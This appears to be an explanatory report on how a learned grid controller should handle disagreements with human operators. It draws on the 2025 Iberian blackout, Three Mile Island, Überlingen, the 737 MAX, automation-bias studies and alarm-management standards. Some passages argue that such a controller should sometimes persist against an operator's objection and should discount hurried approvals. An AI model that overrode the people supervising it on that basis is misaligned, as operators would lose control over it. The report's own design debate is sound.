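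Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* recounts the final minute and a half before the collapse, based on the full report. From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Because they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage and disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts elsewhere within the next two seconds. Each loss reduced absorption and raised the voltage further. By 12:33:24 the system had collapsed. Automatic schemes disconnected customers as designed, but engineers had built them for a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers does not lower a voltage that is already too high.

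According to the trade site Digital Substation, the companies' calculations showed that the system was N-1 secure that morning. In its report *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish transmission grid, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors that "go beyond the N-1 criterion". The company has an interest in this reading, since a failure that exceeds the design standard is easier to excuse. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, instead describes a long-standing weakness in Spain's voltage control. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for that review, and generators' performance was part of the dispute. The expert panel found fault on several sides, including generators that gave too little voltage support and reactors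 that operators had to switch by hand.

On any of these accounts, a contingency analysis could easily have missed the danger. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while the usual European ceiling is 420. Some generators were required to stay connected only up to 435, so a simulated voltage of 434 would have passed the test with almost no margin before plants began to disconnect. Small rooftop solar systems were largely invisible to the grid companies. Some plants had also set their protection to trip earlier than the rules allowed, so a model based on the rules would have kept them running.

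Speed was also a problem. EPRI notes that contingency analysis typically runs every five or ten minutes, and that operators can switch faster than it delivers results. Operators in Spain carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. The final rise and collapse took 84 seconds. According to an excerpt of the final report in the Spanish blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), Spanish voltages were more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds. That was too short to count as a voltage violation on the European incident scale, which requires more than 30 seconds.

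A learned controller could run the N-1 analysis for each command instead of waiting for the next cycle, which would partly solve the timing problem. It would also need a measure of how much more reactive power the grid could absorb after the command. The panel's simulations suggest that more of this spare capacity could have prevented the cascade. If the controller lacks this measure and the voltage is high or changing fast, it should class the command as one it cannot assess, even if every line flow is well within limits.

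### When operators leave N-1 on purpose

After a real failure, the grid is often no longer N-1 secure, so operators regularly have to work outside the rule until they have adjusted the grid. Some company procedures allow for this. In 2006 E.ON Netz let its operators accept flows up to 25 per cent above the alarm threshold for a short time while they applied a remedy. UCTE's definition of N-1 also let a company accept some loss of supply in its own area, as long as the loss was predictable, local and compatible with secure operation.

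A rough calculation shows when it is reasonable to depart from the N-1 rule deliberately. Suppose the operator in the three-line example wants to open one line for half an hour and leave the transfer at 750 megawatts. If each of the other two lines fails once a year on average, the chance that one fails in that half hour is about 1 in 8,760. Using redispatch to cut the transfer by 350 megawatts for the half hour would cost €17,500, at €100 per megawatt-hour. If a failure would cause a local outage costing €15 million, the expected loss is about €1,700, and the operator's choice is reasonable. If it could set off a cascade costing €1 billion, the expected loss is about €114,000, and the operator should pay for the redispatch. A storm that made line failures a hundred times more likely would justify the redispatch even if only a local outage were at stake.

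The failure rates and costs in such a calculation are uncertain, and the costs of the worst outcomes are the hardest to estimate, which is a good reason to keep N-1 as the normal rule. But the calculation indicates what a controller should find out before it treats a departure from N-1 as a mistake: how long the operator intends the departure to last, what the operator will do if the next failure comes, and how far the damage could spread.

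During restoration, operators may have no secure option. After the 2006 split, operators in Germany made seven failed attempts to reconnect the western and north-eastern parts of the grid, and the connection usually failed within seconds. One attempt also tripped two transformers and another line. The eighth attempt succeeded, on a much shorter line closer to the power plants in the west. UCTE acknowledged the risk but judged that slower, more coordinated work could have caused further splits in the north-east, where lines were badly overloaded. A controller that required N-1 security before each attempt would have prolonged those overloads.

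## What do past conflicts between operators and automation show?

Contingency analysis can show that a command is dangerous, but not whether a learned controller should refuse it. Grid accidents offer little evidence on that question because the equipment has mostly done what operators ordered, as it did in Germany in 2006. Accidents at nuclear plants and in aircraft offer more. At Three Mile Island, over Überlingen and aboard two Boeing 737 MAX jets, people and automation acted against each other, and investigators later reconstructed how. In all these cases the automation followed rules that engineers had written, so none involved a learned controller.

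### Three Mile Island: cutting the cooling water

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, but fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so the core still needed water. Rising pressure had opened a relief valve on top of the pressurizer, a tank partly filled with steam that keeps the reactor's water from boiling. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and water escaped through it for more than two hours.

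After two minutes, the falling pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, which poured about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute into the reactor. About two and a half minutes later an operator, Edward Frederick, shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Investigators concluded that if the operators had left injection running, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

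Frederick saw the water level in the pressurizer rising. He had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, because the pressure is hard to control without a cushion of steam in the tank. Normally a high level also meant that the reactor had plenty of water. This time steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The gauge was probably accurate, but the level no longer indicated how much water covered the core.

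Other instruments made the mistake easier. A panel light showed only that the electric power holding the relief valve open had gone off, but it seemed to show that the valve had closed. The drain pipe below the valve reached 285 °F, and one procedure treated 200 °F as a sign of an open valve, but a small leak had kept the pipe close to 200 °F for some time. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind.

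Another crew had made the same mistake in September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the injection of cooling water. Little harm followed, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both this reactor and the one at Three Mile Island, warned in a memo that the same event at full power could damage the fuel. Neither the company nor the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told other plants what operators should do instead. Atomic Insights' blog post *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* argues that the early errors at Three Mile Island followed from how engineers understood such reactors at the time. This is a fair defence of the first few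 minutes, but it weakens later, as the pressure stayed low, water collected in the building's sump, and the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam.

The operators had time to change their minds. According to the chronology in NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), the core began to heat up between 1 hour 45 minutes and 2 hours into the accident. The operators closed the backup valve after 2 hours 22 minutes, and accounts differ as to why. A representative of Babcock & Wilcox remembered asking about the valve by telephone. Frederick once credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also said that the crew had run out of other ideas. In two of these three accounts, someone new to the problem prompted the change, which is modest evidence for escalating a disagreement when time allows.

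### When may an operator stop a safety action?

The bulletin, issued eight days after the accident, told owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety actions. Operators could stop high-pressure injection triggered by low pressure only under one of two conditions. Either the low-pressure pumps were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes, or high-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes and the reactor's water was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point. If that margin was lost after high-pressure injection stopped, operators had to restart it.

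The temperature margin guards against repeating the error made at Three Mile Island. When water is well below its boiling point, large pockets of steam are unlikely, so the level in the pressurizer is a better guide to how much water the reactor holds. Six minutes into the accident, the water leaving the core was at 584 °F and boiling. Under the new rule, no one could have stopped the pumps at that pressure until the water had cooled to about 534 °F.

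The total ban on overriding safety actions lasted 16 days. NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) then let operators override a safety action if continuing it would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the steel vessel around the core. NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), which had already made the same exception for Westinghouse reactors, also told operators not to rely on one reading when others could confirm it.

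*Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, an older guide from the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, says that a protective action should run to completion once it has started, even if it was started by hand. It cites a 1971 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, which requires operators to take a separate, deliberate action to return the equipment to normal.

There are good engineering reasons to keep an emergency action running until an operator resets it. Suppose a leak lowers the pressure, which starts the injection pumps, and the added water raises the pressure again. If the pumps stopped as soon as the low-pressure signal cleared, the pressure would fall, the pumps would restart, and the cycle would repeat until the leak ended. Some actions are also dangerous when half done, such as starting a pump before its outlet valve has opened. Requiring a separate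 reset also gives the operator a reason to check the plant before declaring the emergency over.

"Completion" means that the equipment has finished its programmed sequence, such as opening valves and starting pumps, even if the danger hasn't passed. The completion rule alone would therefore probably not have saved the core at Three Mile Island, where the pumps had reached full flow before Frederick cut them back. The conditions in the 1979 bulletins cover the period after completion.

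A learned controller that rearranges a substation in five switching steps would need a similar rule. An operator who cancels the sequence after the second step could leave the grid in a layout nobody has checked. The controller should either finish or return to a layout it has already tested, unless the operator has seen the effect of stopping midway and still wants to stop.

### Überlingen: two instructions in 36 seconds

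Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges data with nearby aircraft and commands one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision from flight recorders and radar.

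| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down; TCAS commands it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio |
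| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction at once. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the air traffic controller was guiding them down. The controller's repeated instruction to descend ended the discussion, and the crew kept descending.

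The air traffic controller didn't know there was a contradiction. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so it still showed the Boeing in level flight, and no equipment in Zurich displayed TCAS commands. He was working alone at two workstations and was dealing with a third aircraft when the Boeing's crew made its report. Colleagues in Karlsruhe received an automatic warning of the conflict more than two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him, but Zurich's direct lines to neighbouring centres were down that night during work on its systems and came back only 55 seconds before the collision. Nobody answered the calls that got through after that.

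The TCAS computers had no information about the air traffic controller's instructions. They could reverse their commands if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft that would now be told to descend was more than 100 feet below the other. Both jets were descending at nearly the same rate with less than 100 feet between them, so the computers did not reverse their commands. TCAS told the other jet to descend faster, which would help only if the Tupolev climbed. A learned controller that plans around an operator's next action should check whether the operator has taken it, and recalculate if not.

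The written rules were also contradictory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. BFU counts such inconsistencies among the causes of the accident. In October 2002 it recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow TCAS even when an air traffic controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a TCAS command.

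*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' website Code7700, notes that ICAO now gives the collision-avoidance system TCAS precedence over air traffic control. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, makes exceptions only for fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

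Air traffic controllers were already required not to redirect an aircraft after its pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre. The Tupolev's crew never reported its TCAS command, so this rule did not apply. BFU therefore also recommended developing a way to send TCAS commands to air traffic control automatically.

### The 737 MAX: one faulty sensor

The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when a sensor showed a dangerously high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Too high an angle makes an aircraft stall. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. The accident summary *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018* explains that MCAS relied on data from this sensor alone, and that Boeing had not told the pilots about the system.

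The captain used a switch on the control column to bring the nose back up. That interrupted MCAS for five seconds, and then it pushed the nose down again because the sensor reading was still high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who corrected less strongly. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard, and the official report lists nine contributing factors.

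Two switches in the cockpit could have ended the struggle by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had faced similar trouble, used those switches and landed safely. But their entry in the defect log was incomplete, so mechanics did not fix the fault and the next crew had little warning.

In Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used the switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the backup wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people (Albright, 2019, *Case Study Lion Air 610*).

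AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing's design followed official guidance in assuming pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The Indonesian investigators, whose report it quotes, also found that the crew did not understand what the aircraft was doing. An alert could have shown them that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which theirs lacked.

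The redesign made three changes to MCAS:

- It compares both sensors and stays inactive if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more.
- It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high.
- It can't move the tail so far that the pilots are unable to counter it by pulling on the control column.

Boeing also made the disagreement alert work on every aircraft. Arkansas Online (2019) lists better manuals and pilot training among the other fixes.

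For a deference policy, the limits on how often and how forcefully MCAS can act are at least as important as the new handling of the sensors, which Boeing called the most significant change. The limits would let pilots overpower the software even if both sensors were wrong, for example because of ice. Leaving MCAS inactive when the sensors disagree is safe because the aircraft can fly without it, but leaving a reactor's injection pumps inactive for the same reason would be dangerous.

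### Information, time, visibility and authority

| | Three Mile Island | Überlingen | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information people had | A rising level, a misleading valve light and many alarms | Tupolev crew: both instructions; air traffic controller: radar up to 12 seconds old | Pilots: confusing warnings and a nose that kept dropping |
| Information the automation used | Reactor pressure | Positions and heights of both aircraft | One faulty sensor |
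| Time to decide | More than an hour and a half | 36 seconds | Seconds for each push, minutes overall |
| Was the disagreement visible? | Partly: operators knew they had cut the flow, but no display linked it to the falling pressure | To the Tupolev crew only | The effect was visible, but its cause was not |
| Who could end it | The operators | The Tupolev crew | The pilots, if they identified the cause in time |

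"The human must always win" is a common principle, and *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) includes a version of it, "defer to people," among its fourteen rules of thumb for design. The principle fits the 737 MAX, whose pilots were right to fight the software. But at Three Mile Island, operators overrode the automation and damaged the core. At Überlingen the principle doesn't settle what to do, because the copilot and the instructor disagreed, and the Boeing's pilots were following TCAS. Control rooms can have the same problem when an operator and a shift supervisor disagree.

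A rule that automation always overrides the operator would have protected the core at Three Mile Island and kept the aircraft apart over Überlingen, but it would have left the 737 MAX pilots helpless. Experience from routine nuclear operation is also evidence against this rule. NRC's *Issue 8* describes a high rate of needless safety injections between 1969 and 1980, some of which began when operators started pumps by hand. In one case NRC recorded at the Salem plant in New Jersey, an unneeded injection sent water at 61 °F into a reactor at 403 °F. The operators stopped it after two to four and a half minutes. If they had been required to let it run for 20 minutes, the cold water would have flowed at least four times as long.

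The cases differ in how much harm a mistaken automatic action could do. Salem's supplier had calculated that the injection nozzles could take 50 such injections, with even colder water, without excessive stress. An unnecessary TCAS climb usually moves the aircraft a few hundred feet and causes some discomfort. An unnecessary push from MCAS could destroy the aircraft, especially if repeated. A learned controller therefore needs strong grounds to persist in an action that an operator opposes if that action could cause serious damage. Weaker grounds may be enough if the worst result of a mistake is some unneeded redispatch.

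The quality of the data also differed. Reactor pressure was a good indicator of the leak at Three Mile Island, and TCAS used more current information than the air traffic controller had. MCAS acted on one bad reading and could not detect the fault. In these accidents, the automation should have taken precedence when the evidence of danger was good and a false alarm would do little harm, but three sets of accidents are too few to establish a general rule.

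### The overrides that nobody investigates

Successful overrides rarely lead to a long public report. The safe landing before the Lion Air crash is well known mainly because the next flight crashed. NRC's *Issue 75* describes an exception. On 22 and 25 February 1983, a reactor at Salem failed to shut down automatically because both of its trip breakers stuck, and each time operators shut it down by hand. The first manual shutdown worked so well that the plant's staff didn't recognise the automatic failure until they investigated the second one.

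Harmless mistakes also get forgotten, as the one at Davis-Besse nearly was, and so do overrides that stay in force after they are no longer needed. NRC's *Manual Override (Bypass) of Safety System Actuation Signals* (1978) describes plants where operators had overridden a signal so that they could ventilate the reactor building. The override also disabled the automatic closing of the ventilation valves, but the operators didn't know this, and the control room had no continuous indication of it. A learned controller should show every override still in force, name the protection each one removes, and ask operators at each shift change whether to keep it.

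Accident reports are a poor guide to how often operators are right. Suppose operators override 200 automatic actions in a year, 190 of them correctly, and one of the ten mistakes causes an accident. The only public report will describe a bad override, although the operators were right 95 per cent of the time. To get a fairer count, a power company could log every override on ordinary shifts and then simulate what would have happened without it.

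## How well do operators check automated advice?

A log of overrides would show how often operators are right when they disagree with automation, but most of the time they agree with it. Their agreement protects the grid only if they would have noticed a bad proposal. A learned controller that leaves every decision to the operator therefore depends on how well people check advice. Researchers have studied this for more than forty years, though seldom with working grid operators.

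### Harder tasks and less practice

Bainbridge (1983) described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator watches the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, takes over or calls a more experienced colleague. But taking over requires skills that fade without practice. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved an industrial process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made the output swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has only monitored an automated plant for years may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over just when the usual actions no longer work.

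Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge notes that even a motivated person loses attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. And if a company installs a computer because it can weigh more variables than a person can, the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An unaided operator can do little more than this with a switching proposal that rests on 186 simulated line failures. The operator could repeat the contingency analysis in separate software, but this takes time and would probably use the same telemetry.

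Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments to see how people's performance changes with the degree of automation. The degree rises as software goes from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and as it does more of the work at any stage. With more automation, people did better in routine conditions and had a lighter workload, but they understood the state of the system less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when software went from analysing information to selecting actions. In a control room, that is the step from contingency analysis to a controller that recommends a switching plan.

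Experiments of this kind mostly use simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think simple and complex systems differ in kind. Their objection is a good reason not to assume the effects would be the same size in a grid control room. The direction of the effects is easier to believe, since it agrees with Bainbridge's argument about practice and with interviews and questionnaires for the 2025 thesis *Being in Control*, in which power systems experts expected automation to make operators' work more passive and system failures harder to handle.

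### Automation bias and disuse

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. An operator may carry out a bad recommendation, or may miss a problem because the software gave no warning. Suppose an operator orders a line opened and the controller gives no warning. The operator may assume the command is safe, when the controller gave no warning only because its model leaves out the neighbouring grid.

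Disuse is the opposite mistake, in which people reject automation that would have helped them. False warnings can easily cause it. Suppose operators give 10,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous, and a controller warns about 95 per cent of the dangerous commands and 2 per cent of the safe ones. It will give about 219 warnings, of which only 19 will be correct. An operator who dismisses every warning unread will be right 91 per cent of the time, but will let through all 19 dangerous commands that the controller caught. If the controller warned about only 0.1 per cent of safe commands, about two thirds of its warnings would be correct, and reading them would be worth the operator's time.

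The same operator can trust a controller's proposals too much and its warnings too little. If the proposals are nearly always good and the warnings are nearly always false, the operator will learn to accept the proposals and ignore the warnings.

### Students at a simulated chemical plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested advice from a learned controller in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 47 participants were students with little knowledge of chemical engineering or control rooms. Everyone had alarm lists and written procedures on screen. One group also had a suggestion box, which used a probabilistic model to show the likely cause of the problem and the relevant steps of the procedure. When a step required a setting, such as nitrogen flow, a reinforcement learning agent suggested the exact value.

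Each participant wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch while working through three faults of 15 to 18 minutes each. In two, the pressure in a methanol tank fell and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply or slow a pump. The third, in the heat recovery section, could overheat the reactor and set off an overflow of alarms.

| Measure | Result in the group with advice |
|---|---|
| Time to react and to recover | Shorter |
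| Match with the procedure's prescribed action | Closer |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Final state of the plant | Nearly the same |
| Overall performance score | Lower |
| Situation awareness | Lower |

The eye tracking showed that during critical alarms, participants with advice looked more at the suggestion and less at the procedure, their main means of checking it. When alarms overflowed, they struggled both to recover the plant and to follow the suggested values precisely.

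The study is a weak guide to how operators would behave. Its participants were novices, in reported groups of 23 and 25 people (48 in total). Its abstract also reports better situation awareness with the advice, and its discussion reports better overall performance, but the comparison of the two groups shows that both were worse. The drop in situation awareness is probably the more credible result because it fits the pattern that Onnasch and colleagues found.

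A more important limit for deference is that Abbas and colleagues treated the agent's suggestions as ideal and counted any departure from them as an error. Their results therefore show how well people followed good advice, but not whether anyone would have caught bad advice. One participant who compared the suggestions with the written procedures recovered more slowly, and with worse consequences, than another who followed the suggestions closely. This compares only two people, but checking will often look like wasted time in an experiment where the advice is always right.

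An experiment can distinguish checking advice from merely following it if some of the advice is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses this design with people from the US Military Academy and the general public, who judge whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They decide before and again after receiving advice, which may be right or wrong and comes with high or low confidence. Telling aircraft apart by three features is far simpler than running a grid, but a power company could use the same design in its training simulator.

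### One engineer and a neural network

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment closest to a grid operator's work, though it had only one participant. The experiment tested ACAT, a tool that recommends remedies when contingency analysis predicts a violation. ACAT compares the grid with known stable states and works out steps to move it towards one of them. A neural network then checks whether those steps would cause new violations.

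The participant in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience of real-time control room operation. After a day that included training, he solved seven problems on a simulated grid of 118 substations in a replica control room. He solved each problem with ACAT and without it, on different days.

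| Problem | Difficulty | First attempt without ACAT (seconds) | With ACAT (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage in the north | Easy | 591 | 0 |
| High voltage in the west | Easy | 462 | 103 |
| Line overloads after a line loss | Easy | 417 | 630 |
| Overload after a transformer loss | Medium | 468 | 918 |
| Risk of voltage collapse after a line loss | Medium | 605 | 721 |
| Voltage collapse after a transformer loss | Medium | 289 | 148 |
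| Possible blackout after a line loss | Hard | 560 | 746 |

The participant was slower with ACAT on four of the seven problems. The zero in the table is for a problem he had already seen twice and solved from memory. The study had one participant, and the order of trials varied between problems, so the times can't show whether ACAT helps operators in general.

He ignored ACAT's advice partly because it identified equipment by number. Operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. ACAT also often proposed disconnecting customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and he solved every problem without doing so. It never suggested switching a line or starting an idle power plant, both common remedies. On a five-point scale, he rated his trust in ACAT at around 2 in most problems, and his trust in the written procedures at 3 or slightly more. He also said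 he had used the tool too little to judge its reliability.

Some of this was disuse. On the transformer overload, the engineer took almost twice as long with ACAT and made extra checks, but his final remedy needed much less intervention in the grid. He still had little trust in the tool, apparently because it had given poor advice on other problems and presented its advice awkwardly. The pilot doesn't show how false warnings would affect trust, because ACAT gave recommendations and did not object to the engineer's commands.

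The operator who came up with the fast solution to the transformer loss in the west had ACAT available. In a test copy of the grid, he first found a remedy that removed every violation. On the console that stood in for the real grid, he left out one of the remedy's steps, switching a reactor. He was highly confident that the shorter version would work, but it left the grid further outside its limits than his attempt without ACAT had. A learned controller could have caught the omission by comparing the commands he entered with the plan he had just tested.

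### What working operators say

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators said that volatile generation now requires more active balancing work, and they regarded automation as essential. They also worried about its reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Past experience with too many tools, and with outdated ones, had made them hesitant. Fifteen operators can't represent the whole profession, and their attitudes may not match what they do on shift. The survey does suggest that operators will have some distrust of a new controller because of their experience with earlier software.

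Similarly, air traffic controllers continuously assess how far they can trust their colleagues, their institutions and their tools, according to *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026). The paper recommends training them on the strengths and limitations of any AI agent they work with, which is what the engineer in the ACAT pilot felt he lacked. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), expert instructors assessed AI agents in a certified simulator. This tests whether the software is competent, but doesn't measure how often a busy air traffic controller would notice its mistakes.

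### How much is a quick approval worth?

An operator's approval is useful evidence only if the operator approves good proposals more often than bad ones. In terms of odds,

odds that an approved proposal is bad = odds before approval × *P*(approve | bad) / *P*(approve | good)

where *P*(approve | bad) is the chance that the operator approves a bad proposal and *P*(approve | good) is the chance for a good one.

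Suppose 5 per cent of a controller's proposals are bad, and a hurried operator approves 98 per cent of the good ones and 90 per cent of the bad ones. Then 4.6 per cent of the approved proposals are bad, so approval gives the controller almost no information about whether a proposal is good. If a careful operator approves 95 per cent of the good proposals and only 20 per cent of the bad ones, the figure falls to 1.1 per cent.

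If a learned controller objects to a command and the operator confirms it two seconds later, the operator has probably not read the objection. The confirmation still settles who made the decision, but it adds little evidence that the command is sound.

Speed alone is an imperfect measure of how well an operator has checked the advice. The engineer in the ACAT pilot solved one problem instantly because he remembered it, and his result was much better than on his first attempt. An experienced operator may likewise recognise a familiar situation at a glance. It would help if the controller also checked whether the operator had opened the relevant simulation, tested the command, or given a reason specific to the case.

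The controller could also account for how overloaded the operator is. Abbas and colleagues trained a statistical model on the plant's readings, its alarms and the participants' actions on screen. During the alarm overflow, it predicted with 95.8 per cent accuracy which participants would fail. The data came from the same group of students, so the accuracy may be lower for professionals. Such predictions could still help the controller decide when to give less weight to an approval, as long as the company doesn't use them to grade its staff.

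Refusals also vary in how informative they are. The engineer often disregarded ACAT because he distrusted the tool as a whole, and such refusals reveal little about the individual proposals. A refusal is much more informative when the operator explains that the plant to be started is closed for repairs. A screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" misses much of what an operator knows because it doesn't record the reason. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that GridOptions reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance because the operator has to weigh several plans instead of accepting or rejecting one. This is plausible, but they support it with design principles rather than a trial that counts operators' mistakes.

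### What only the operator knows

Even an operator who checks numbers badly may know something decisive that the controller doesn't. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes grid operators as choosing remedies mainly from experience and then validating them in a simulation tool. Learning a different grid can take them months. Some of what they know is how particular equipment behaves, for example that a breaker tends to stick in cold weather. They also get information by telephone that is only minutes old.

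During the third fault in the chemical plant experiment, adjusting the cooling water from the control room didn't work, so the participant called a supervisor, who said that someone had to fix the problem on site. From then on, the right action in the control room depended on what a worker elsewhere in the plant was doing. Software that reads only temperatures and flows would have no record of that call.

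On a grid, a command that looks unsafe to the controller can be the safer choice because of information the controller lacks. Suppose a crew on site phones the operator in the three-line example to report a cracked insulator, and expects the line to fail within the hour. The operator orders that line opened without first reducing the transfer, and the controller correctly flags that this breaks N-1. If the operator waits and the line fails, the city is left with the same two lines, but after a short circuit that could injure the crew.

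Companies can put some of this knowledge into data, for example by connecting the controller to work permits and outage schedules. Operators will still hear news by phone before these records are updated, so the controller needs a quick way to prompt them for what they know. Their answer may be wrong or out of date, since a crew can misjudge a fault or leave the site without telling anyone. Recording who reported the damage and when would let a colleague verify it. The controller's calculation remains useful after the operator has explained, because the grid is still not N-1 secure with the damaged line open, and the controller can immediately show how far to cut the transfer.

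## How can a controller warn an operator who is already busy with alarms?

An objection from a learned controller demands attention from an operator who is usually already dealing with alarms. Objections and alarms tend to arrive together because commands look most dangerous when the grid is already in trouble, which is also when alarms come fastest. Refineries and chemical plants had to deal with crowded alarm screens long before anyone proposed learned controllers, and most of what their engineers worked out also applies to objections.

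### When is a message worth an alarm?

Most alarm practice comes from three documents. ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation, IEC 62682 is the international standard based on it, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of companies that use industrial equipment. All three were written for process plants, but grid companies can borrow from them.

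The two standards define an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. A message that requires no response belongs in a log or on an ordinary display. For example, an operator who has just ordered a breaker open doesn't need an alarm when it opens. Before engineers add an alarm, they write down what could cause it, what the operator should do about it, how long the operator has, and what happens if nobody acts. They set the alarm's priority based on the time available and the consequences of not acting.

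High priorities have to be rare to be useful. The usual target is about 80 per cent of alarms at low priority, 15 per cent at medium and 5 per cent at high. The guidance also gives approximate rates for each operator:

| Measure | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Average rate that is probably acceptable | 1 alarm per 10 minutes, or 144 a day |
| Highest average rate an operator can manage | 2 alarms per 10 minutes, or 288 a day |
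| An alarm flood begins | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| An alarm flood ends | Fewer than 5 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Share of time in flood | Less than 1 per cent |

These rules of thumb come from process plants and may not hold exactly for a grid control room, where a single storm can trip a dozen lines, but they give a rough idea of how often a controller can object without overloading the operator. Suppose the alarm system produces five alarms an hour and the operator gives 30 commands an hour. A controller that objects to one command in ten adds three messages an hour, for a total of eight, which exceeds the acceptable average of six. If it objects to one command in a hundred, the operator will hardly notice the difference.

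The controller should not raise an objection as an alarm if it doesn't need a timely response. For example, if an operator's command is secure but costs slightly more than necessary, the controller can record the cheaper option for the operator to review after the alarms have subsided.

### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning upset several units at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. A valve that should have let liquid out of one vessel stayed shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, and the excess eventually reached the pipes that carry waste gas to the flare. More than four hours after the trouble began, one of these pipes broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously.

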